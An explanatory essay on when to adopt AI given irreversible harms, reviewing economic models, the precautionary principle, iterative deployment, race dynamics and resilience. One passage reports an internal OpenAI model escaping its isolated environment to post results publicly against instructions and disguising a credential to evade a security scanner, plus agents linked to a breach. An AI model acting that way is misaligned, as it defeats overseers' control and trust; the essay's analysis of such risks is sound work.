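The left side is the immediate gain. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and ρ is the discount rate. The bracketed term is the present value of what a trapped sector would lose, which is the old technology's output plus any damage from AI beyond what AI produces.

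In their example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, its average arrival time is 20 years, and half of the sectors using AI would be trapped. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4%, the old technology grows by 2% a year, and both technologies start at the same level. The rule then gives these shares of sectors that should be using AI:

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | AI grows 2.6% a year | AI grows 3.8% a year |
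|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years with the slower AI and almost 60 with the faster one. Adoption of the faster AI is ahead at first but soon falls behind. Its potential damage grows along with its abilities, and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses only a small share of them. Where the damage would be smaller than AI's output, faster growth justifies faster adoption instead.

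Companies have a reason to deploy sooner than society would want, because they bear only part of the damage. In the worked example, a company that bore only a quarter of the loss would value irreversible deployment at 14 and waiting at 8.5, so it would deploy immediately, even though society would do better if it waited.

The long timetable depends heavily on the inputs. A possible loss of five times a sector's output, with a 50% chance that it couldn't be stopped, would justify a lot of caution about any technology. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the initial 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI researchers, to allow for lesser disasters. They also treat losses of output as differing only in size, whereas other economists have built separate models to weigh growth against extinction.

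Their most important assumption is that evidence about the danger arrives at the same rate however many sectors use AI. They defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They acknowledge that early adoption might instead speed up learning, and leave that case for later work.

### Learning by doing

Gans (2024; final version published 2025), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, uses a two-period model. If a technology is harmful, the probability of discovering the harm in the first period equals the technology's rate of adoption. For example, if 30% of the economy adopts it, there is a 30% chance of discovering the harm. Gans calls learning about harms without adoption in the market "lab learning".

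| Source of information | If people can reverse deployment | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Deploy faster | Deploy more slowly if prospects look good, or possibly faster if they look bad |
| Learning by waiting | No change | Deploy more slowly if prospects look good, otherwise no change |

Each entry compares the best first-period decision with what it would be if nobody could learn anything.

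The case for speed is strongest when deployment is reversible. Suppose the chance of harm in the worked example were 25% instead of 15%. The government would lose 2.5 on average in the first period, so it would never deploy if it couldn't learn. If deployment reveals whether the system is harmful and the government can then withdraw it, the second period is worth 7.5 on average, for a total of 5. Deploying to learn is worth the first-period loss as long as the chance of harm is below one third.

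In Gans's model, the best plan when deployment is irreversible is often to start with part of the economy. With the original 15% chance of harm, that means deploying the system in about 71% of the economy, then extending it to the rest if no harm appears. This plan is worth about 5.5, slightly more than deploying everywhere at once. With a 21% chance of harm, deployment would lose money if nobody could learn from it, but starting with about 47% of the economy is worth roughly 1.4.

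The link between adoption and detection is a simplification, and it greatly understates how well small trials can detect some harms. If a system injures one user in 1,000, a trial with 10,000 users will almost certainly include at least one injury. But a trial of that size might reveal nothing about effects on elections or wages, which may not appear until most people use the system.

Gans similarly argues that laboratory tests work well if a product behaves the same way once people start using it, which is broadly true of drugs and building materials. They are less informative about AI that changes how people behave. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that Gans thinks are hard to assess without real use.

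This reasoning doesn't apply to every danger. Before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it gives useful advice on making a pathogen, and the alternative is to wait for someone to make one. Gans's argument is mainly about harms with precedents in earlier information technology, which he separates from the catastrophic risks people associate with more general AI. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommended small experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

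A small pilot can be worthwhile even if waiting alone would reveal nothing. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models a company that can deploy AI, run a pilot or wait. A pilot beats waiting exactly when the expected value of what the company learns exceeds the pilot's cost. Faster progress in AI can also make a company more reluctant to commit, because a system installed today may capture little of next year's improvement. Tewari works for an investment firm, and his model counts only the company's own profit. But the same reasoning applies to society in the original example. If a harmless pilot would reveal the truth, it would be worth running at any cost below 3.5, even though waiting without one would be a mistake.

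### When more information does not mean more caution

In the worked example, better information always strengthens the case for waiting. Epstein (1980) proved in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* that this is true of any all-or-nothing choice that also fixes what happens in the next period. If waiting is best when little information is coming, it remains best when more is coming.

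But governments and companies can often choose how far to go. A health service might use an AI system in a tenth of its hospitals or in half of them. Epstein found that when people can choose the amount, the prospect of better information can lead them to keep either more or fewer options open. A planner who can pave any share of a piece of farmland should pave less if better information is coming. A person deciding how much to save may save less, which leaves fewer options for later.

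Suppose someone has 100 to spend over three years. Money saved from the first year to the second earns nothing. Money saved from the second to the third has an even chance of quadrupling or of losing three quarters of its value. The saver strongly prefers steady spending, and gets a satisfaction of −1/*c* from spending *c* in a year. If the return will stay unknown until the third year, the best plan is to save 71.1 in the first year. If the saver will learn the return at the start of the second year, the best plan is to save 70.3. Knowing the return lets the saver divide the remaining money better between the last two years, so they need slightly less of it and can spend more in the first year. Spending cannot be undone, so in this example better information leads to more of the irreversible action.

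Epstein's general condition uses J(*x*, π), the best expected payoff from the second period onwards, given a first-period choice *x* and revised probabilities π. More information lowers the best *x* if the slope of J with respect to *x* is concave in π, and raises it if the slope is convex. If the slope is neither, more information can raise or lower the best *x*.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that exceptions are rarer than this suggests. In one of Epstein's cases, a company buys machinery before it knows the price of its product, and more information sometimes leads it to buy more. Narain and colleagues argue that this need not be an exception, because buying more machinery can be the flexible choice if the company can't easily replace machines with workers. They accept the saver as a real exception, but attribute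 it to a reluctance to shift spending between years. If benefits simply add up over time, as in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the case for flexibility still holds.

The worked example adds up benefits in this way, so Epstein's objection doesn't affect it. A country with a severe shortage of doctors might be more like the saver, since later benefits are a poor substitute for treatment now. It could have reason to deploy a medical system more widely even if better information was on its way.

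### Irreversible losses from delay

Delay can also cause irreversible losses. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days. US regulators authorised it on 18 December, after a trial with about 30,000 volunteers. By then, countries had recorded more than 1.5 million deaths from the disease. Manufacturers couldn't have produced enough doses to prevent most of them, and nobody knew in January that the vaccine would work, but some people died while researchers were testing it.

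The worked example already includes losses of this kind. If the benefit of 10 includes lives that a safe system would save in the first period, subtracting those lives again as a separate loss from delay would count them twice. But the average doesn't show who bears the losses, such as patients who die in the first period and so can't benefit from a better decision in the second.

Delay does further harm if it reduces later benefits, for example because a disease has spread beyond control. Suppose the second-period benefit of a safe system would be 10 without delay. Waiting one period would still be better than irreversible deployment as long as that benefit stayed above about 5.9.

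Regulation also has costs that governments can't recover. A specialised testing centre for AI, like the fishing fleets that the OECD text mentions, would have few other uses. If a government would learn nothing by waiting without the centre, building it is worthwhile only if it costs less than 3.5. Collingridge's dilemma applies to rules as well as technologies. *Radical Optionality*, an online essay, warns that a government that acts early may lock in badly designed rules.

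A rule that expires unless lawmakers renew it would keep more options open than a permanent one. But if companies expect a restriction to disappear soon, they may prepare to deploy the moment it ends instead of investing in safety.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a less mathematical response to the same problem. Its weak form, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, only rules out using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. A government can therefore delay an AI system without first proving that it is harmful, but it doesn't have to. The principle also gives no way to choose between waiting and allowing a deployment that the government can later withdraw.

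The strong form requires action against any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Some versions also place the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. In the worked example, the strong form would forbid deployment at a 15% chance of harm. It would also forbid deployment at a 1% chance, even though irreversible deployment would then be worth 19 and waiting only 9.9.

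Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Refusing a new drug puts the patients it might have saved at risk, and approving it creates a risk of side effects. If an AI system would detect cancers that doctors miss, the strong form forbids both deploying it and holding it back. Sunstein suggests that people think the principle gives clear advice because they notice some risks and overlook others. In particular, they tend to feel losses from a new technology more keenly than the benefits they miss without it.

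Supporters can avoid the contradiction by applying the burden of proof only to new activities. The principle then gives a definite answer, but supporters must justify favouring the existing situation. They could argue that a developer who injures people bears more responsibility than a regulator who fails to help them. This version also deals poorly with learning by doing. If only deployment can produce evidence of safety, the developer can never meet the burden, and the government gets 0 instead of the 11 available from a system that it can withdraw.

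The philosopher Stephen Gardiner narrows the principle differently in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He recommends choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only if people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. In the worked example, the worst result of waiting and learning the truth is 0, compared with −40 for deployment that the government can withdraw and −80 for irreversible deployment, so Gardiner's rule would favor waiting if all three conditions held. The first does not hold in the example, where the probabilities are given, but it might hold in a real decision about frontier AI.

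In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein's own replacement for irreversible harm is to give up value to keep options open, up to what the flexibility is worth. In the worked example, that means giving up as much as 3.5 for the chance to wait and learn. A reliable way to withdraw the system would be worth up to 6 if waiting taught nothing, but only 2.5 if waiting revealed the truth, because the government would then have a better alternative.

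Sunstein argues that when harm could be catastrophic, governments should consider how bad the worst outcomes would be as well as how likely they are, and sometimes add a margin of safety. They should still weigh the costs and dangers of the precautions. Li cites a stronger idea from the philosopher Hans Jonas, the "heuristics of fear", which gives disproportionate weight to catastrophic outcomes when consequences are irreversible.

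How much extra weight to give harms is a value judgement. In the example, the harmful system causes a loss of 40 a period. Deployment that the government can withdraw is better than waiting as long as the government counts that loss as less than about 57. A government that gave the loss about 42% more weight would therefore wait.

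## The argument against ungoverned speed, premise by premise

The value of keeping options open can justify waiting in a single decision. The critics' case against fast deployment also depends on what developers can foresee, how they behave under competition and what rules would achieve. An influential early statement of that case is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues wrote in 2023 and *Science* published in May 2024. They warned that people might "irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems" and that governments were not preparing fast enough.

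Martin Wolf of the Financial Times concluded in *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a September 2026 column in The Irish Times, that slowing innovation would be hard, practically and politically, but was the right decision. In June, he had suggested in *Mundo precisa regulamentar IA* that the United States and China agree on some kind of AI disarmament treaty.

The argument has five premises:

1. Some harms from AI are irreversible.
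2. Developers can't reliably foresee these harms before deployment.
3. Without a safety framework, deployment outruns people's ability to learn about the harms and repair them.
4. Competition stops developers from slowing down alone.
5. A framework would prevent enough harm to justify its cost.

Bengio and colleagues make all of these claims, though not as a numbered list. The first is the easiest to defend, because nobody can recall published model weights or make people forget leaked data. But the most serious example, a permanent loss of human control, is still an inference.

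### What follows if the premises are true

If all five premises hold, governments should require a safety framework for deployments that could cause irreversible harm, and the framework should apply to competing developers at the same time. Many advocates on either side make broader claims than this.

The argument doesn't imply that governments should stop all AI development, or even slow all deployment. A hospital's appointment software poses no irreversible danger that would justify holding it back. The argument also doesn't imply that any framework is better than none, since a rule that requires testing for the wrong dangers costs money without preventing harm.

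The argument also doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely, but it doesn't need to. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a later paper Bengio co-wrote, points out that an unlikely event can be just as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough.

Finally, the premises don't show that one country should slow down alone. If competition between companies defeats caution by any one of them, competition between countries may do the same. Wolf's treaty is meant to solve this problem, and an editorial in The Irish Times (2026) also called for international agreement, on the grounds that the industry cannot set its own rules.

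### Learning by releasing

OpenAI has the best-known reply to the claim that developers can't foresee harm. It argues that they don't have to if they use iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually more capable systems, watching how people use each one, and improving the safeguards for the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, says this approach helps to "enrich our understanding of safety and misuse" and "give society time to adapt to changes". The company used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap. It now expects a continuous series of systems, and argues that in that case "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

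OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. During limited, monitored use by staff, it behaved in ways that the company's tests had missed. In one task, it was told to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment and then posted the results on a public website. In another, it disguised a login credential so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it.

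OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless on its own. When the company replayed earlier situations, the new safeguards caught much more of the bad behaviour and missed only minor cases. It then restored limited access.

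The model's public post was harder to undo. OpenAI quickly closed it, but other people had already seen the result, which was a faster way to train a small language model. Six later record-setting entries in a public contest cited it. This leak was harmless, but a leaked method for attacking power stations would have spread in the same way.

OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the same day it linked agents from its hacking tests to the breach of Hugging Face. Close monitoring had caught one set of failures while another continued for weeks.

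Iterative deployment also assumes that people will be able to act on what they learn, which they can't do if the first serious error is final. If a developer makes 50 releases, each with a 1% chance of irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 39%. A good record offers limited reassurance. Even if each release had a 26% chance of disaster, ten releases in a row would be safe about one time in 20.

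Gradual progress in a model's abilities can also produce a fairly sudden change in which tasks it can complete. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step task without error 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager of Oxford University said that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and differ only slightly, but that some of OpenAI's new systems could differ a lot from earlier ones.

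OpenAI accepts part of this objection. Its 2025 statement lists "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible outcomes and says the company may limit some systems to trusted users or release tools made by an AI instead of the AI itself. Its earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the company would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. The remaining disagreement is largely about who decides when the balance has shifted, and on what evidence.

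The critics' argument also has a difficulty, because a framework based on testing before release would prevent nothing if developers could foresee nothing before deployment. The argument therefore needs tests to catch some dangers but not all. Bengio and colleagues take this middle position, writing that tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, and that developers often discover abilities only after deployment. They conclude that developers should leave large safety margins and bear the burden of showing, in a structured case open to challenge, that the risks are acceptable.

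### GPT-2, a warning that did not come true

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. The company published only a small version, with 124 million parameters, and held back the largest, with about 1.5 billion. OpenAI said it was concerned that people would use such models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*). MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some researchers thought withholding the model was a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

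OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits. In November, when the company published the full model, its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It added that the company couldn't know about every threat, and that determined people could build similar models anyway.

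Six years later, OpenAI cited the episode as an example of "outsized caution" that came from expecting a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagreed. He wrote on X that the release had been gradual, with lessons shared at each step, and that none of the caution depended on expecting a leap. Nolan reports that Brundage feared the company was creating a burden of proof under which people would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before acting on a concern.

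A precaution can be sensible even if the harm never occurs. If a harm has a 10% chance of happening, nine out of ten precautions against it will look unnecessary afterwards. In this case the precaution also had little downside, since it delayed a fairly weak model by about nine months.

But the episode counts against confident predictions about particular models. OpenAI knew GPT-2 better than anyone and still overestimated the danger. Repeated false alarms could also make people ignore a real one. The company's more general forecast is harder to dismiss. In August 2019, its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* predicted that the problems of large models would grow over time, and the 2026 models that can break into other companies' systems are far more dangerous than GPT-2.

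### How quickly AI spreads

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that deployment is outrunning society's ability to adapt. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing products, and adopting those products. Methods can improve quickly, but most economic and social effects depend on adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades.

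Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little for productivity. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings, reorganise work and train people differently. Similarly, a survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

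Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The hospital software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor use failures like this to explain why hospitals and other cautious users adopt AI slowly. The case also supports the critics' claim that tests before deployment can badly mislead.

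Economic data fit the slow view so far. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, cites a US measure of labour productivity that removes the effect of people and machines working harder. It rose only 0.2% in a year. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来* ("AI and Our Economic Future"), compares the economy to a chain in which the tasks machines can't yet do are weak links that hold back the rest. These tasks slow AI's effects without removing them. If AI eventually automates nearly all of them, he thinks growth could exceed 5% a year, compared with a long-run American average of about 2% per person.

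If adoption takes decades, people have more time to notice lost skills or growing dependence. This weakens the critics' argument about harms that require widespread use, but it weakens their argument about misuse much less. In a 2026 article, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything.

### Resilience or restriction

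Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 article replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the economy but thinks that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They judge how extraordinary a measure is by whether it restricts activity because of anticipated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

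The US export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 had three features that Kapoor and Narayanan oppose. Officials acted on a weakness that researchers had found, not on an attack. The burden fell on Anthropic and its customers instead of on anyone misusing the models, and the government imposed the controls by letter. California's SB 53 is much more ordinary, because elected legislators passed it and it mainly requires disclosure. So a government can adopt a safety framework without taking the kind of action they oppose.

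One objection to restricting access to AI is practical. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no such bottleneck, and freely available models trail the best ones by only a few months. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, governments would need ever stronger controls over what people may publish. The American government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. It eventually dropped most of those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

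They would instead invest in resilience, so that society can withstand and recover from harm wherever it comes from. Their example is software that finds security flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed unaided people for years and are free to download, but have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better. For biological threats, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would help against attackers whether or not they used AI.

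The events of 2026 support both sides. Hugging Face contained its intruders before it knew who they were, an example of resilience in practice. But most of the activity came from an unreleased model, so slow adoption protected nobody. A school or small hospital would probably have done worse than a technology company. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect a difficult transition for poorly defended organisations, and they blame weak government for the lack of investment.

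The two approaches partly overlap. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could help if it gives defenders, such as hospitals and power companies, time to prepare.

A deeper disagreement is about harms nobody could recover from. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI, and warn that drastic measures against uncontrollable systems would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They describe this future as the median outcome and don't put probabilities on it. The case for a safety framework rests mainly on outcomes far worse than the median, so it could hold even if their forecast of the most likely future is right.

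### Caution under competition

The Irish Times' *We have to manage the AI revolution* (2026) says AI will be hard to regulate partly because businesses are competing with each other, and the United States with China. Bengio and colleagues write that such competition may also force companies and armies to cut back on human checks of AI decisions.

OpenAI's record provides some evidence. The company promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the long-term risks of highly capable AI, but Nolan reports that it never kept that promise, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This doesn't show that competition was the cause, since managers might have wanted the computing power for products even without a rival. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework is more direct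 evidence, because it explicitly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a risky system.

Governments add to the pressure. In The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), John Thornhill quotes President Trump: "Whoever wins AI, wins!"

Yet developers have also accepted delays. OpenAI held back GPT-2 and paused its long-running model, and Anthropic first offered Mythos only to selected partners. OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6, though at the government's request. None of these examples shows a company giving up its lead for long. No customers were waiting for the internal model that OpenAI paused, so none could leave for a competitor.

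Linford (2026) reports in *Beijing calls the AI slowdown a Cold War playbook* that in September 2026, OpenAI and xAI backed Anthropic's call for a slowdown. Washington rejected the idea, and China's foreign ministry called it fearmongering. A company risks little by supporting a slowdown that governments are unlikely to arrange, so the statements alone don't show what the companies would do.

In a simple game, two labs each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives one lab's payoff in two possible situations.

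| What the labs do | Racing is tempting | Slowing together is best |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 4 |
| This lab races and the other slows down | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| This lab slows down and the other races | 1 | 1 |

If a lab's best outcome is to race while the other slows down, each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Only a penalty or some other change in the payoffs will stop them. If the best outcome is for both to slow down, a lab will do so if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Reliable inspections might then be enough to prevent a race. In both situations, a lab would rather both slowed down than both raced, so it might publicly call for a joint slowdown in either case.

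The evidence therefore supports a weaker premise. Developers sometimes slow down alone, but for short periods or when it costs them little. This premise is enough to justify common rules where safety requires a long or expensive delay.

### Whether a framework is worth its cost

Bengio and colleagues assert that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation", but they don't estimate either. The comparison depends on the framework's cost, the chance of disaster, the size of the loss, and the share of disasters the framework would prevent. Suppose a framework costs $20 billion a year and prevents one in five disasters that would each cost $10 trillion. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of such a disaster would otherwise be above 1%. If it prevents only one in 50, the chance would have to be above 10%. A badly designed framework can therefore cost more than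 it saves even if the danger is real.

Bengio and colleagues try to limit the burden of rules by linking them to what AI can do. Strict requirements would take effect automatically when systems reached specified abilities, and relax if progress slowed. Small, predictable models would face few obstacles. Such rules would be relatively light if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, although someone would still have to measure the abilities accurately.

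A comment in SciTechDaily's *Leading AI Scientists Warn of Unleashing Risks Beyond Human Control* dismisses the complaint that regulation stifles innovation, on the grounds that sandwich shops face more rules than AI companies do. That comparison may show that AI faced few rules in 2024, but not that more rules would do more good than harm. Thornhill gives a better reason to act early. He warns that a disaster could provoke public anger and regulatory overreaction. If so, a moderate framework now might spare developers a harsher one later.

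### Safety measures that postpone failure

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne challenge the assumption that preventing failures reduces harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk would make her climb safer for a while, but she would then fall from higher up and might die.

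They apply the same reasoning to AI in four steps. First, a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, will certainly occur. Second, the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be. Third, safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. Fourth, people shouldn't do things they expect to make matters worse. It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, but think it is surprisingly hard to escape.

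A simple model shows how much depends on failure being certain. Suppose the first failure causes damage of 1 if it happens in the first year, 2 in the second, 3 in the third and so on. A safety measure cuts the yearly chance of failure from 50% to 25%. The table gives the expected damage from the first failure, depending on how long the danger lasts.

| Danger lasts | Without the measure | With the measure |
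|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 years | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 years | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| For ever | 2.0 | 4.0 |

If the danger never ends, failure is certain and the measure doubles the expected damage. If researchers solve the underlying problem within four years, or governments stop the increase by then, the measure helps because failure may never happen.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve fast enough to avoid failure. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment. Near-perfect safety also requires great precision, because almost any careless use of power can do damage. Even if defences keep up on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect failures if the AI industry keeps building more powerful systems indefinitely, but they don't show that it must keep building them.

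The argument also counts only the first failure. If AI keeps growing more powerful whether or not there are disasters, halving the yearly chance of failure halves the total expected damage over any period. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village is obviously right, even though it makes the first successful attack larger. They reply that AI may be different, because an early failure might lead people to prevent later ones. That can happen, but people can also learn from smaller accidents, as OpenAI did when it changed its monitoring after the Hugging Face breach, which killed nobody.

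Finally, the argument assumes that a safety measure doesn't reduce the damage when a failure happens. Cappelen and colleagues allow that fixed handles on the rock could be worthwhile, since the climber could grab them as she fell. A system that both prevents attacks and limits their damage might be worthwhile for the same reason.

The argument by Cappelen and colleagues applies most to safeguards that let a developer go further, such as the classifier that allowed Anthropic to bring back Fable. That classifier is a bit like a climber's chalk, while a rule that stops developers from building or releasing more powerful systems is more like telling the climber to come down. They mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible implications. Their reasoning suggests that a framework needs stop rules as well as safeguards, so it does not favour unrestricted speed.

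### Rules that protect large companies

A safety framework may also help the largest AI companies by making it harder for others to compete. Suppose compliance costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but 25% for one with sales of $20 million. Large companies can also afford lobbyists, and may persuade officials to write rules around the tests they already use.

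European privacy law offers a partial precedent. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites before and after the General Data Protection Regulation began to apply in 2018. A week after it took effect, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and the market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall effect disappeared by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising. So regulation can favour large companies, but not always permanently.

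Governments can reduce the problem by applying strict rules only to the most powerful models. Bengio and colleagues would concentrate scrutiny on systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, which few start-ups could afford anyway. But this exemption helps companies trying to catch up less, because they would have to pay for compliance just as they became serious competitors. It also may not help publishers of open-weight models, because a rule that requires developers to be able to withdraw a model would exclude them regardless of their size. A secret standard, such as the one the US government uses, gives another advantage to companies with good connections in Washington.

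Some critics of the industry have particular reason to take this objection seriously. In *Administrar a revolucao da IA*, another June column, Wolf fears that AI could concentrate wealth and power so heavily that democracy gives way to autocracy. A framework that left frontier AI to three approved companies might reduce the risk of an accident while making that outcome more likely. But leaving AI unregulated might not prevent it, because the cost of training frontier models already keeps most competitors out.

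## What long-term technological resilience means and how to measure it

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, while critics of fast deployment doubt that society can recover as quickly as developers release new systems. Finding out who is right would require measuring resilience, but people use the word in several ways, and "long-term technological resilience" has no settled definition.

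Shorter terms such as "technological resilience" and "systems resilience" have fairly similar definitions. Fraunhofer's *Technological Resilience*, a reference entry on the German research organisation's website, uses wording from a European project on critical infrastructure to define the term as a system's ability to resist, absorb, accommodate and recover from a hazard so that essential services continue. A draft international standard from ISO/IEC (2024) describes systems resilience as the ability to avoid, withstand and recover from adversity. IEEE, an engineers' association, uses a definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that adds preparing for change and adapting to it. None of these definitions specifies a period, so "long-term" still has to be defined.

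### Two meanings from ecology

The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling did much to bring the idea of resilience into the study of systems. His 1973 paper *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* distinguished how quickly a system returns to its usual state after a shock from how large a shock it can absorb before it shifts to a different state. Holling at first used "resilience" only for the capacity to absorb shocks, but in 1996 he applied it to both, calling speed of return "engineering resilience" and capacity to absorb shocks "ecological resilience".

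One of his examples was the spruce budworm, a moth whose caterpillars strip Canadian fir forests. Its numbers explode and collapse every few decades, so the forest is rarely in a steady state, yet the insect and the trees have both persisted for centuries.

A system can also have the opposite combination. Let x be a lake's fish stock as a share of the most the lake can support, and suppose the stock changes each year at a rate of

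r × x × (x − a) × (1 − x).

If x falls below a, too few fish find mates and the stock dies out. Here are two lakes with different values of r and a:

| | Lake A | Lake B |
|---|---|---|
| Growth factor, r | 10 | 1 |
| Point of collapse, a | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Time to make up half of a small loss | About 4 months | About 10 months |
| Sudden loss that wipes out the stock | More than 20% | More than 80% |

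A manager who had seen only small losses would think Lake A the more resilient, until anglers took a quarter of the fish one summer. Similarly, an office might restore its AI scheduling tool within minutes after every brief outage, but have nobody who could draw up a schedule if the supplier went bankrupt. Its quick recoveries would be little evidence of how it would handle that larger shock.

### Knowledge and the capacity to adapt

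In economics, Pierre-Alexandre Balland, David Rigby and Ron Boschma used "technological resilience" in 2015 to mean a city's capacity to keep producing technical knowledge through adverse events. They looked for sustained falls in patent applications from 366 American metropolitan areas between 1975 and 2002. Cities coped better if their expertise was closely related to technologies they did not yet specialise in. For instance, a city of camera makers might move into medical imaging more easily than a city of shoemakers.

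Resilience in this sense also includes the ability to develop something new when the old arrangement fails. Patents are an uncertain measure of that ability, and AI could make them less reliable. If AI systems did most of the inventing, patent applications could keep rising while the number of people who understood the inventions fell.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines resilience to AI as society's capacity to adapt, and adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing which capabilities developers build or how those capabilities spread. Harm usually comes from a chain of events in which somebody uses AI dangerously, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. People can intervene before each event by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm, or remedying its effects.

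Suppose criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving up their passwords. The company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' contact details hard to find. It can defend itself by training staff to spot fake messages and letting very few employees open sensitive files. As a remedy, it can store some false documents among the real ones, so that a foreign government that buys the stolen files can't rely on them.

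Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. The online essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives road safety as a success. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 because of seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving, even though the number of vehicles kept growing. But cars had been common for decades by then. Smoking, another of the paper's examples, also took decades to bring under control after its dangers were widely understood.

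The speed of the cycle therefore matters as much as its existence. A society that takes five years to complete it will fall steadily behind a technology that creates a serious new danger every year. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that some risks could do irreversible damage if left unchecked even briefly. Society would need to complete the cycle for these risks before the harm occurs.

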